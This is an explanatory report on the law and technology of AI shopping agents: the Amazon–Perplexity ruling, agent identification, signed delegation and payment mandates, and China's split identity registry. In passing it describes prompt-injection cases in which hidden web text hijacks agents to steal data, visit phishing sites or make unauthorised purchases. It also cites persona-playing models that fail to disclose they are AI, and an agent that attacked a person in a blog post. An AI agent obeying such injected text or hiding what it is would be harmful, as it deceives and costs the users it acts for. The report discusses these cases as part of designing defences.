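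Both websites objected to another company operating inside their customers' accounts against the websites' wishes, and the difference, though real, has little to do with that objection. It also makes liability depend on how an agent is built. Some agents use a browser that runs in the provider's data centre, and Cooley warn that a provider might still be the one accessing a website if its servers contact the site directly or it controls its agent more closely. The same order for paper towels could therefore be lawful through one agent and a breach of hacking law through another. Providers now have a reason to run agents on customers' own machines, where websites find them hardest to spot.

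### Why criminal law mattered in a civil case

Amazon sought an injunction, but people can also be imprisoned for violating the statute it relied on, and the statute's words mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. Under the rule of lenity, a court resolves real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the defendant. The judges had few precedents on AI agents and none that fitted, so they declined to extend a law against computer break-ins to a shopping assistant. They also worried that if Perplexity was breaking in, its users could be criminally liable for helping.

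To protect users from a charge of helping Perplexity enter Amazon's computers, the court oddly named them as the people who enter. This would leave users more exposed than before if Amazon's ban on unidentified agents made the entry unauthorised. They are protected because the statute also requires that access be unauthorised, and a customer with a valid account has permission to use it. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court asked whether the gates to a system are up or down for a particular person, and was wary of making criminals of people who merely break a website's terms. But it expressly left open whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can.

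EFF had offered the judges another argument, based on *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit reasoned that nobody needs authorisation to view web pages that are open to everyone. Most of Amazon's product pages are, but the argument doesn't cover an agent that places an order from inside a password-protected account, so it could not have decided the whole case.

The court also found that Amazon had not shown the kind of harm that justifies an order before trial. Amazon complained that the Assistant might choose a worse price or slower delivery, but this complaint was abstract, since a disappointed shopper would presumably blame the Assistant rather than Amazon. Amazon's evidence of security risks was also limited.

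### Security against choice

Amazon's best argument for labeling agents is security. Hidden text on a web page can hijack an agent. Kaba cites reports from 2025 that attackers could use Comet to steal data, and that Comet would visit an obvious phishing site and ask the user for bank details. If a hijacked agent empties a customer's gift card balance, Amazon will have to deal with the complaint. A store that knows which sessions are automated can require extra confirmation for them, or block them quickly after someone discovers a flaw.

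Advertising gives Amazon another reason to insist that agents identify themselves. Sellers pay Amazon when shoppers click on their adverts, and Amazon can't easily exclude clicks from an agent that looks like an ordinary Chrome browser. A seller can therefore be charged for a click on an advert the customer never saw, even if nobody intended fraud.

Amazon also argues that it should be able to decide who does business in its store. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) quotes a spokesperson who compares agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

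Perplexity replies that Amazon has already given the customer access, and that the customer may choose which software to use. It compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in addresses and card details at checkout. It also told reporters that Amazon cares more about showing people adverts than about making shopping easier. Insurance Journal (2025) notes that Amazon is developing its own shopping agents. A company that can block rival agents can use that power to favour its own, whatever reason it gives for blocking them.

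EFF points out that companies have long used hacking law against comparison shopping tools, and that in 2020 Facebook threatened the makers of a browser that only changed how Facebook looked. EFF argues that Amazon's reading of the law would let websites forbid password managers or the screen readers that blind customers use.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, were concerned about protecting investigations by journalists and researchers. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that they often can't examine large platforms without automated tools. In one study that EFF describes, researchers used such tools to send Airbnb hosts requests that were identical except for the guests' names. Guests with distinctively African American names were 16 percent less likely to be accepted.

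These are strong arguments against treating an unwelcome agent as a burglar, but weaker ones against requiring it to label itself honestly. A screen reader that labels itself works just as well, as long as the website doesn't then block it. Research is the exception. ProPublica's reporters investigated Amazon's price rankings with a program that imitated an ordinary shopper, and found that Amazon was hiding the best deals from many customers. If the program had identified itself, Amazon could have shown it different rankings.

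Amazon makes a better case for requiring shopping agents to identify themselves than for being allowed to block them. But identification also makes agents easy to block, so providers have little reason to offer it voluntarily unless the law also gives agents some right of access.

### If the provider did not enter, the user did

The ruling frees Perplexity by attributing the act to its customer, much as the drafters of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treated software as a tool of the person using it. The judges tried to keep the ruling from being cited in other disputes, such as the hotel's claim for $900 from a traveller whose agent overspent. They wrote that they were not creating a general regime for AI agents, and limited the decision to "access" under these statutes on the evidence before them. They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant in other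 contexts, including tort.

The ruling wouldn't help OpenAI much in the lawsuits over Hugging Face either, because if an agent is a tool, OpenAI was the one using it.

In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks where this leaves those users. They agreed to Amazon's conditions when they opened their accounts, but Perplexity took the action that breaches them. A shopper may not know what label Comet sends and probably cannot change it. This is a clear case of what Lee calls a shadow principal, since the company made the choice and the customer is held responsible for it.

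### Suing over a broken term

Sites ask different things of agents. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and accept its decision about whether they may stay. eBay's user agreement, as updated in February 2026, bars buy-for-me agents and bots that place orders without human review unless eBay has given permission. In July 2025, Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, added a notice to those shops' instructions for bots forbidding automated purchases without a final review step. Of the three rules, this is the one that would have saved the traveller from the $900 room. An agent could satisfy Shopify without revealing that it is software, and could identify itself to Amazon without any person looking at the order.

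A site that finds an agent breaking its terms has several possible claims.

| Claim | Likely defendant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The user, or a provider that accepted the terms itself | One order causes almost no measurable loss |
| Inducing users to break their contracts | The provider | Proving that it knew of the terms and meant to bring about the breach |
| Trespass to the site's computers | Whoever sent the traffic | California requires harm to the system |
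| Getting around a technical barrier | The provider | The barrier must protect copyrighted work |

Amazon is unlikely to sue its customers for buying things. It can close their accounts without going to court, and that would worry most people more than a claim for a few cents. The claim against Perplexity for inducing a breach is more promising. Amazon told Perplexity about its terms several times, so Perplexity can hardly deny knowing them. Perplexity may also have accepted the terms when it ran its own Amazon accounts in 2024, though a court might not extend that agreement to a browser that customers now run themselves.

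A trespass claim is a poor fit for an agent making ordinary purchases. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a former employee's unwelcome emails to thousands of Intel's staff were not trespass because they neither damaged the company's computers nor impaired how they worked. An agent buying paper towels uses about as much of Amazon's capacity as a person would. The claim is stronger against heavy traffic. In 2000 a federal court stopped an auction comparison site from sending eBay up to 100,000 requests a day, partly because other sites might have done the same.

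### The ticket bots of 2007

An older case suggests that a software maker can lose in court even when its customers are the ones using the software. RMG Technologies supplied ticket brokers with a program that bought tickets from Ticketmaster in bulk and got past the puzzle meant to keep bots out. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction against RMG. It found that Ticketmaster would probably win its claims for copyright infringement, circumvention of technical protections, and breach of the website's terms. The hacking claim failed at that stage because Ticketmaster had not shown the required $5,000 loss.

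Goldman calls the facts murky, but understands that the brokers ran the software while RMG helped in the background, for instance by passing their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG. He wonders whether the Perplexity ruling implies that Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether the older Ticketmaster case means that Amazon ought to win on some other theory. The second reading seems better, because the two courts were applying different laws, and a company can break the law by supplying the means to breach a contract or defeat a barrier, even if it never enters anyone's computer.

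RMG's position was worse than Perplexity's in some ways. Its program was designed to get past the site's defences, and its customers took scarce tickets from the public. Comet is a general browser, and ordinary goods on Amazon, such as paper towels, are not scarce. Perplexity's closest equivalent to the puzzle is the barrier Amazon introduced in August 2025. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity changed Comet to evade that barrier, the evidence will count against Perplexity whichever claim Amazon brings. In 2016 Congress banned getting around the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, but general retailers have no similar statute.

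### Amazon's next moves

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing before 11 judges. The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case returned to the district court. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which Constantin describes as relying on contract law. It also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The appeals court's reasoning depends heavily on its account of how those servers work, so a serious error there could revive the hacking claim.

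Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. The message also helps Amazon, because a customer who has read it can't later claim not to have known about the rule. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta, which had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, says the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods.

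If Muse does hide what it is, Amazon still recognised it. A site with fewer engineers may be unable to, and the easiest way to exclude agents depends on their cooperation. Websites publish a file called robots.txt that sets out where automated visitors may go. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon used this file to turn away the software that ChatGPT sends to look up live information for its users. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file has no legal force, so bots can ignore it. The file also lists bots by name, so it can exclude only agents that give their real names, and not one that calls itself Chrome. Signed web requests would stop an agent from using another's name, but a site would still have to decide what to do with visitors that give no name.

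## How could a transaction show who stands behind it?

A shop that receives an order may want to know whether an AI agent placed it, which company runs the agent, which customer the agent is acting for and what that customer allowed it to do. The table lists ways of showing this, from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Who can check it | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | Nobody | Nothing by itself | Whether any of it is true |
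| Browser label | Nobody | Nothing by itself | Which software sent it |
| Signed web request | The website | Which provider's key signed the request | Who the customer is and what they allowed |
| Delegation credential | The website, or another agent | That a particular account authorised this agent, within stated limits | Whether the customer wants this particular purchase |
| Signed payment instruction | The shop, the wallet and the payment companies | That this purchase fits limits someone approved | Whether that person understood the limits, and who benefits |

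### The agent's own word and the browser's label

An agent can identify itself as AI in any channel, including by telephone, as the bot that called Dave Strauss's restaurant did when he asked, but models do not do this reliably. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025) audited 16 open-weight models, each playing a professional such as a neurosurgeon or a financial adviser. When asked about their expertise, the models disclosed that they were AI in 3% to 74% of trials, depending on the model. These were chatbots playing a role, so the figures may not apply to agents that place orders. The audit also did not test whether a model would name its principal, and even an agent that accurately repeats what it was told may pass on a false name.

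The user-agent string, the label at issue between Amazon and Perplexity, is no better as proof, because any attacker can copy a string containing an AI system's name (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems*, 2024). A data thief's program can therefore pass for a well-known agent. Checking a request against the provider's published internet addresses doesn't help if the agent runs on the customer's own computer.

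Providers could add the user's name and permissions to the label. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, think this isn't enough, because the website still couldn't verify those details. But they think labels could help websites direct agents to the right place. A website's robots.txt file could send any visitor calling itself "AgentBot" to a page built for agents, where it could present stronger proof of who is behind it.

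### How a digital signature works

The stronger methods all depend on digital signatures. A computer generates a pair of very large numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the owner's software calculates a short string of characters, the signature, from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature was made from that message with the matching private key.

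The test fails if anyone has changed the message by even one digit, so a signature on "shoes, $112" does not work for "shoes, $212". Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Someone could still copy the whole signed message and send it again, so signed messages normally include a time and a number that the recipient accepts only once.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message. But the public key is only a number, so the recipient needs a reason to believe it belongs to a particular company or person. Usually a third party vouches for this, as when a browser checks that a bank's website is genuine.

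### Signed web requests

HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, lets software sign its requests to websites. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, has been adapting it for bots and agents under the name Web Bot Auth. An agent's provider publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its website. When the agent requests a page from a shop, it sends that address, a creation time, an expiry time and a signature. The shop fetches the key and uses it to check the signature. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025.

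OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent with a private key. Nobody without that key can pass off another program as the agent, so a shop can safely admit agents from providers it trusts. But the signature doesn't show who the customer is. A restaurant that wants to accept a regular guest's agent and refuse a reseller's would see a valid OpenAI signature on both.

The signature also covers only the parts of the request that the provider chose to sign, which may be little more than the website's address and timestamps. The shop then cannot use it later to prove what the agent ordered. And an agent can hide by leaving out the signature, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either.

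People who run open-weight models can sign too, by publishing a key on their own website. The signature proves only that whoever runs the agent controls that website.

### IDs for individual agents

Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one user's session with the system. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information about the instance, such as the system's documentation, earlier incidents, and links to any agents that created it or that it created.

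Forgers could alter such an ID on its way to the shop, invent one in a respected provider's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and the provider's signature exposes an invented ID. To stop someone reusing a genuine ID, the provider has to bind it to what the agent sends, so that a copy won't be valid with anything else.

In one of the paper's examples, a user sets up an agent to run telephone scams, and the agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police trace the sub-agents to the original agent and then to the user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that investigators could probably do the same with internet addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time. They also note that the scammer could avoid IDs by choosing companies that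 don't issue them, unless the telephone company refuses calls without one.

They recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents make payments or contact people. They wanted services to stay open to agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how often those agents could make requests. For people who run their own agents, they suggested something like Let's Encrypt, which automated issuing security certificates to websites.

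### Delegation credentials

An agent's ID may show which agent is asking, but a shop also needs to know what the user permitted. Many agents now act through the user's own login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation, because the website may be unable to tell the agent from the user. It recommends giving the agent an access token, a small signed file that names both the user and the agent.

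Such tokens already exist for ordinary software. Under a standard called OAuth 2.0, a calendar app can read someone's flight bookings without their airline password. But *AI Identity* explains that the standard assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes in a single step from one program to one service. An agent that buys something overnight, or passes the work to another agent, breaks these assumptions.

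South and colleagues would extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. Their design has three tokens:

- **The user's ID token**, which the login company signs, identifies the user.
- **The agent's ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- **The delegation token**, which the user signs, refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it.

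Together these make a delegation credential, a signed record of who authorised an agent, to do what, and until when. The identity in it is only as reliable as the login company's checks. A free email account may prove little more than access to the mailbox.

The limits have to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce, such as "spend at most $300" rather than "book a good hotel." South and colleagues suggest that users describe the limits in their own words, then check the formal rule that a model writes from that description. They acknowledge that people may miss translation errors, and that hidden text could make the model write a more permissive rule. Asking users to approve every doubtful step creates another problem, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

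South and colleagues argue that credentials would reduce the need for the law of apparent authority, since a counterparty could check an agent's authority directly. A credential could protect the hotel as well as the traveller, because a traveller who had signed one with a $1,000 limit could hardly deny that the agent was allowed to spend $900.

### Signed payment instructions

A delegation credential can cover many tasks, such as "manage my travel". A signed payment instruction is narrower and ties the customer's permission to one purchase or a defined series. The most detailed public design is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), whose main document is a signed record called a mandate. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the wallet and the payment companies what the agent may pay.

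AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop hidden text from hijacking an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. For protection, it relies on checks by ordinary, predictable software at the shop, the wallet and the payment company. The customer must also approve the mandates on a screen that no AI model controls.

AP2 accepts two kinds of signature as the customer's. In the first, a bank or another trusted body issues the customer a credential, and the customer's device signs with it. In the second, the agent's provider obtains the customer's consent and signs with its own key. The second is easier to set up, but it proves only that the provider vouches for the customer's approval. If the customer and the provider later disagree about what the customer approved, the main evidence comes from the provider, which has an interest in the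 outcome.

Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes. Eco, a company that works with digital currencies, explains that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol signs the agent's identity into its web requests, which AP2 does not do, so the two can work together. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers restricted to approved uses. PayPal, describing an earlier version of AP2, explains that the card issuer learns from the payment mandate that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

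### Who uses these schemes in late 2026

The use of agents has grown faster than the means of checking them. According to Meta figures reported in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), 10 million people in the United States downloaded Muse in 40 days, and its purchases averaged more than $200. Birch also notes that Visa announced live transactions by agents in July.

Shops, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a customer told an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which sets technical standards for the chips in payment cards, has published a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments.

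Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry has yet to resolve who is on the other end of an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it. He has an interest in saying so, because his organisation's members pay to take part in developing a solution, but the card industry's unfinished drafts support his claim.

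Shops may have to support several schemes. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns them against waiting for a single winner, since there probably won't be one. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) covers one effort to connect the schemes. A large retailer can afford to support four protocols, but a small shop will depend on whatever its payment company offers.

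The American government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The paper proposes showing how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents, limit what the agents may do and keep records linking their actions to people. It concentrates on agents that organisations use internally, whereas a shop needs a way to check agents it has never dealt with. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies.

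### Buying shoes for under $120

Suppose a user wants running shoes for under $120 and doesn't want to wait at the screen. With AP2, plus a check for withdrawn permission from South and colleagues' design, the purchase could go like this:

1. The agent finds two suitable models and two shops that sell them. It drafts the limits: one pair of either model, from either shop, for at most $119.99, before midnight.
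2. A screen that no AI model controls displays the limits. The user approves them with a fingerprint, and the phone signs them with the user's private key. The signed limits include the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them.
3. The user puts the phone away. The agent fills a basket at one shop, and the shop signs a statement of what it will sell: one pair, $112 in total.
4. The agent signs its acceptance with its own private key. The acceptance includes a short code calculated from the shop's statement, which would change if anyone altered the basket.
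5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the user's wallet. The wallet tests the signatures, confirms that $112 is within the limit and that it is before midnight, and releases a payment code for this purchase only.
6. The agent sends the payment code and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop tests the signatures and the deadline, and checks that the user approved this model and this shop. It also asks whether the user has withdrawn permission.
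7. The shop's payment company confirms that the payment code belongs to this basket and takes the $112.
8. The shop and the payment company each sign a receipt, which refers to the mandate they accepted.

If the user later complains, the mandates and receipts show what the user's key approved, what the shop offered and what the agent accepted. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves others to decide how long anyone must keep these records and how a dispute should proceed, and it does not specify who bears the loss.

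The wallet checks the price limit in step 5 because AP2 puts that limit in the payment mandate, which the shop doesn't need to see. The standard limits in the checkout mandate cover only products and shops. Keeping the price limit from the shop helps the user, since a shop that saw it might raise its price to $119.99. But a hotel would not see the traveller's $300 limit either, so the traveller would find it harder to hold the hotel to that limit if the wallet wrongly let a $900 payment through. A court might then have to decide whether the hotel counts as knowing what its payment company knew.

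AP2's list of what a shop must verify doesn't include the check in step 6 for withdrawn permission. AP2 instead recommends the shortest workable deadline, and the mandates in its documentation last one hour. That suits a purchase this evening, but another of its examples, buying shoes once the price drops below $100, could take weeks. A user who changes their mind in the meantime needs a way to cancel that the shop or the wallet will detect.

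The next table shows what happens if something goes wrong.

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses a $135 pair | The wallet refuses, because the price exceeds the limit |
| Hidden text persuades the agent to buy a handbag | The shop refuses, because the user approved only shoes |
| A thief attaches the signed payment mandate to another basket | The payment company refuses, because the code does not match |
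| The agent orders a pair from each shop | Each order is valid alone, and the wallet may or may not refuse the second |
| The shoes cost $115 and delivery costs $9 | The wallet refuses $124, even if the user meant only the price of the shoes |

Double orders are the weakest point, because each shop sees only its own sale. AP2 requires the predictable part of the agent's software to wait for a rejection before it signs again, but only permits wallets and payment companies to reject a second order. Having the wallet count orders is safer, since the agent itself may have gone wrong.

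These checks could also affect who pays for a mistake. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, if two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the party that followed it can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by doing the same. South and colleagues compare their credentials to such a procedure. A shop that agreed to check mandates but sold the agent a handbag without checking might have to undo the sale.

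### When another company's agent helps

Suppose the user's agent passes the search to a bargain-hunting agent from another company. If the bargain hunter only recommends a pair, the user's agent can sign for it as before, and the purchase goes through. The mandates and receipts don't record the bargain hunter's involvement, even if it recommended that pair to earn a commission. Anyone trying to trace the recommendation would need both companies' logs.

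If the bargain hunter places the order itself, the shop should refuse it, because the user's mandate contains the public key of the user's agent and the bargain hunter's signature doesn't match that key. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation from one agent to another. The user's agent could lend its private key to the bargain hunter, and the shop would then accept the order, but the records would name the wrong agent. Investigators would face the same problem as with the unclaimed copy of Claude in the story by Arbel and colleagues.

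A chain of credentials would work better. The user allows the first agent to spend $119.99 at either of two shops, and the first agent signs a narrower permission for the bargain hunter, say $115 at one shop within the hour. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, would require the shop's system to check every link and confirm that no agent passed on more authority than it had. If the bargain hunter's permission allowed $150, the chain would fail this check. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets services cap the length of a chain.

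Shops cannot yet count on receiving such a chain. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that carries one in verifiable form. The chain also breaks if any company in the middle doesn't issue credentials. As a supplement for agents that communicate in ordinary language, South and colleagues suggest that the second agent write a formal version of its limits, which the first agent or the user approves before work begins. The companies would then discover early if one system had read "under $120" as a limit per shoe.

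Even a perfect chain would not show whether the user had agreed to the bargain hunter's involvement. A human agent generally needs the principal's authority to appoint a sub-agent, so the user's original credential should state whether the AI agent may pass the task on.

### When someone steals a key

The damage depends on which key the thief has. With the agent's private key and a copy of the user's mandate, the thief can place an order that passes every check, but only for the approved shoes, from the approved shops, below $120. AP2's standard limits don't include a delivery address, so the thief could still have the shoes sent to a different address unless the shop or the wallet checks it separately. AP2 lets developers define new limits, and an address would be an obvious one to add.

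A thief who has the user's own key can sign new mandates with any limits the wallet accepts, so phones usually keep such keys in a protected chip that requires a fingerprint or a code. A provider's signing key is the most valuable to a thief, because where the provider signs for its customers, the thief could forge approvals from all of them. AP2 requires providers to keep that key out of the agent's reach. PocketOS's access token was not protected in this way.

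A user who notices the theft can withdraw the agent's permission, but this stops the thief only if the shop learns of it before accepting an order. Suppose the thief copies the agent's key at two o'clock, the user withdraws permission at three and the thief orders at four. Unless the shop checks for withdrawals, it will accept the order, because the signature is valid and the permission doesn't expire until midnight. In describing their Chinese system, He and colleagues make the same point, since a withdrawal takes effect there the next time a service verifies a request. A service that verifies only at login could let a thief continue for the rest of the session.

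An order at half past two would pass even the careful shop's check, and its signature would not show whether the thief or the agent placed it. The user would then need other evidence, such as the delivery address or the provider's record of where the agent was running. American law allows for this, because a security procedure that worked properly can help to show that an electronic record was a person's act but is not conclusive. Card rules also still protect a cardholder against a stranger's unauthorised purchase, though in practice a valid signature may make the bank harder to persuade.

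### What a valid signature leaves open

AP2's documentation overstates what a signed mandate proves when it calls the mandate "non-repudiable" proof of the user's intent, meaning that the user cannot later deny it. The signature shows that somebody passed the fingerprint or code check while the device displayed certain limits, but not that they read them. Someone who has approved forty purchases this month may approve the next without noticing that the agent has listed the children's version of the shoes, or that the shop accepts no returns. The shop can prove what was on the screen, and contract law will often hold the user to it, but this assigns the user the risk of not reading rather than proving what they intended.

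A signature also can't show that the signer had the right to give permission. A teenager may know the code to a parent's phone, and an office assistant may have the company's wallet but no authority to buy shoes with it. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority behind it. It proposes a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. A registry could catch an unregistered agent, but it would still depend on someone having entered the right person.

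The named person may not be the one who benefits either. Suppose the shoes are a limited edition and the shop allows one pair per customer. A reseller pays fifty people $20 each to approve a purchase on their own phones and hand over the shoes. All fifty are straw principals, yet every signature is valid and each person understood what they were signing. Chan and colleagues compare the problem to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, where the seller can check the buyer's identity without learning who will drink it. To find the reseller, the shop would have to look beyond the credentials, for instance at fifty pairs going to the same address.

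## Can a user be traceable without being named to every business?

The shop in the last example could notice fifty pairs of shoes going to one address because a business that posts parcels learns names and addresses regardless of what an agent discloses. Most sites an agent visits don't need that information. An agent looking for a hotel in New York might check forty sites and book through one. If every site required the traveller's legal name before responding, thirty-nine businesses would have the name without having sold the traveller anything.

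Someone harmed by an agent eventually needs the name of the person behind it. Scott Shambaugh had nobody to sue over the blog post in which an agent attacked him, because the agent's operator confessed anonymously. But someone other than the business that deals with the agent can keep that name.

### Reasons to withhold a name

A legal name makes profiling easy, because people change their email addresses much more often than their names. Two companies that have the same person's name can combine what they know about that person. A booking site that recognised a traveller who paid $900 in March could show them more expensive rooms in June.

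Every copy of a name can also leak. If each of the forty hotel sites has an independent 1% chance of losing its records to hackers in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. One leaked booking could endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner.

Small firms also have reasons to withhold their names. If a manufacturer's agent identifies the company when asking ten suppliers for the price of an unusual component, it may reveal a new product to a supplier that also serves a rival. People who use an agent to publish criticism of an employer or a government may only dare to do so anonymously.

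He and colleagues add that online platforms have repeatedly exploited the identities they collect. As a remedy, they propose a form of identity escrow, in which a trusted body holds identifying information and releases it only under set conditions. Commercial providers already do something similar, since a court can order them to hand over account records. But each provider holds the customer's details and instructions together with a record of the agent's steps.

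### How China's system splits the information

The system that He and colleagues described in July 2026 divides this knowledge between two government bodies. The first author works for Red Date Technology, a Hong Kong company, and has a commercial interest in the joint venture that operates the system. The co-authors include staff of the State Information Center, which owns most of that venture. The team wrote before the system launched, reported no measurements, and acknowledged that outsiders cannot reproduce it.

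| Body | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | A reference number and the person's true identity | Which agents the person has |
| State Information Center, part of China's economic planning apparatus | The same reference number and the agents linked to it | The person's name |
| China Internet Network Information Center, which manages .cn web addresses | The agent's address and public key | Any link to a person |
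| A shop or other service | The agent's address and proof that a verified person is behind it | Who that person is |

Only the reference number connects the first two sets of records, and no credential contains it. The ministry gives each organisation a different number for the same person, so the State Information Center cannot use its number to look the person up elsewhere.

A user links an agent in four steps:

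1. The user opens the State Information Center's app, which sends them to the ministry's online identity service. The ministry checks who they are, partly by scanning their face.
2. The ministry sends back the reference number and confirms that the person is real. The State Information Center gives the user a digital identifier without learning their name.
3. The user installs a piece of connecting software on the phone or computer where the agent runs. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
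4. The State Information Center registers the public key and issues a credential, which states that a verified person is behind this agent.

The user goes through the first two steps only once and repeats the others for each new agent. Companies follow similar steps, but a state register of organisations confirms their identity.

The Ministry of Public Security already had an identity authentication service for people logging in to websites. Its *Measures for the Administration of the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service* (2025) provide for a "network number" of letters and digits that corresponds to a person but contains no readable personal details.

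The design assumes that people run agents on their own devices or their own cloud servers. It would do less for a customer of a service like Meta's Muse, because the provider would still have the customer's account.

### Tracing a fraudulent order

Suppose an agent orders twenty phones from a wholesaler in Shenzhen for 80,000 yuan, on 30 days' credit. The phones go to a rented locker and nobody pays. The wholesaler accepts orders only from linked agents, so it has a record of the proof that this one presented. The trace would go like this:

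1. The wholesaler finds the record, which contains the agent's address, and reports the fraud to the police.
2. A legal authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number for that agent.
3. The authority then orders the Ministry of Public Security to reveal whose number it is.
4. The authority puts the two answers together and has a name.

The State Information Center never learns the person's name, and the ministry's identity service never learns which agent placed the order. The authority still has to show that the person intended to cheat the wholesaler.

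The wholesaler cannot trace anyone itself, or start the search with a subpoena as an American plaintiff could, so it depends on an authority agreeing to act. He and his colleagues accept this drawback because a method that let victims identify users would also let companies identify them.

Their account is less clear about ordinary debts. They list breach of contract among the harms that justify tracing, but they also see a danger in tracing spreading from serious crime to civil disputes. A wholesaler with an unpaid invoice and no evidence of fraud would not know whether it could get the user's name.

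### Did it launch, and must people use it?

He and colleagues expected the system to open to the public between July and September 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. It is easy to confuse with a different network that opened at about that time. Securities Times's *CAICT's Agent Identifier and Identity Network Opens to the Public* reported in October that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, had begun a trial of this second network through centres in cities including Beijing and Xiamen. The network registers agents, checks their identities and helps them find one another. The report does not mention any division of records between two agencies.

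In June, China also published seven national standards for connecting agents, partly to make the agents easier to trace. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) describes the standards as guidance. By late July, more than 2,000 agents had received identity codes under them, according to CCTV News's *Issuing "AI" an ID Card!* (2026).

No Chinese rule appears to make linking compulsory. In July, He and colleagues wrote that no legislation required it and that people could still run unlinked agents. Xinhuanet's *Eleven Departments Publish Provisions on Distributed Digital Identity* (2026) reports that eleven government departments issued rules in November for a wider digital identity scheme, effective 1 March 2027. The rules, published in full in Sina Tech's *Notice on Issuing the Provisions on Distributed Digital Identity* (2026), make registration voluntary and only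 encourage the use of these identities for agents. They also bar the companies that offer the identities from using verification records for profiling or targeted marketing, and they let users issue their own credentials authorising someone to handle business for them.

A voluntary credential can become hard to avoid if most banks, shops and booking sites require it, because a person's agent could do very little without it. This would be hardest on people whose faces the ministry's scan fails to recognise, since they cannot link an agent at all.

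### Does only attribution have legal force?

He and colleagues argue more broadly that when an agent's action has legal consequences, only a reliable way to trace it to a specific person afterwards carries legal force. They value monitoring, reputation and prevention, but think none of these is enough to give a victim a remedy.

The example of the twenty phones mostly supports this. Monitoring alone would leave the wholesaler with nobody to claim against. A bad rating for the agent might protect the next wholesaler but would not compensate this one. Prevention works better, because requiring payment in advance would have avoided the loss for much less than the cost of a trace. But sellers often have to offer credit to win business, and a fraudster could have paid with a stolen card.

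The thesis is close to true by definition for lawsuits seeking compensation, since someone has to pay a judgment for money. It is too strong as a claim about law in general. Microsoft got a court order to seize a website before it had publicly named any of the people it was suing. A victim may also have a claim against the agent's provider without ever learning who the user was. And a restaurant that takes a deposit can keep it when a customer doesn't show up, without tracing anyone or going to court.

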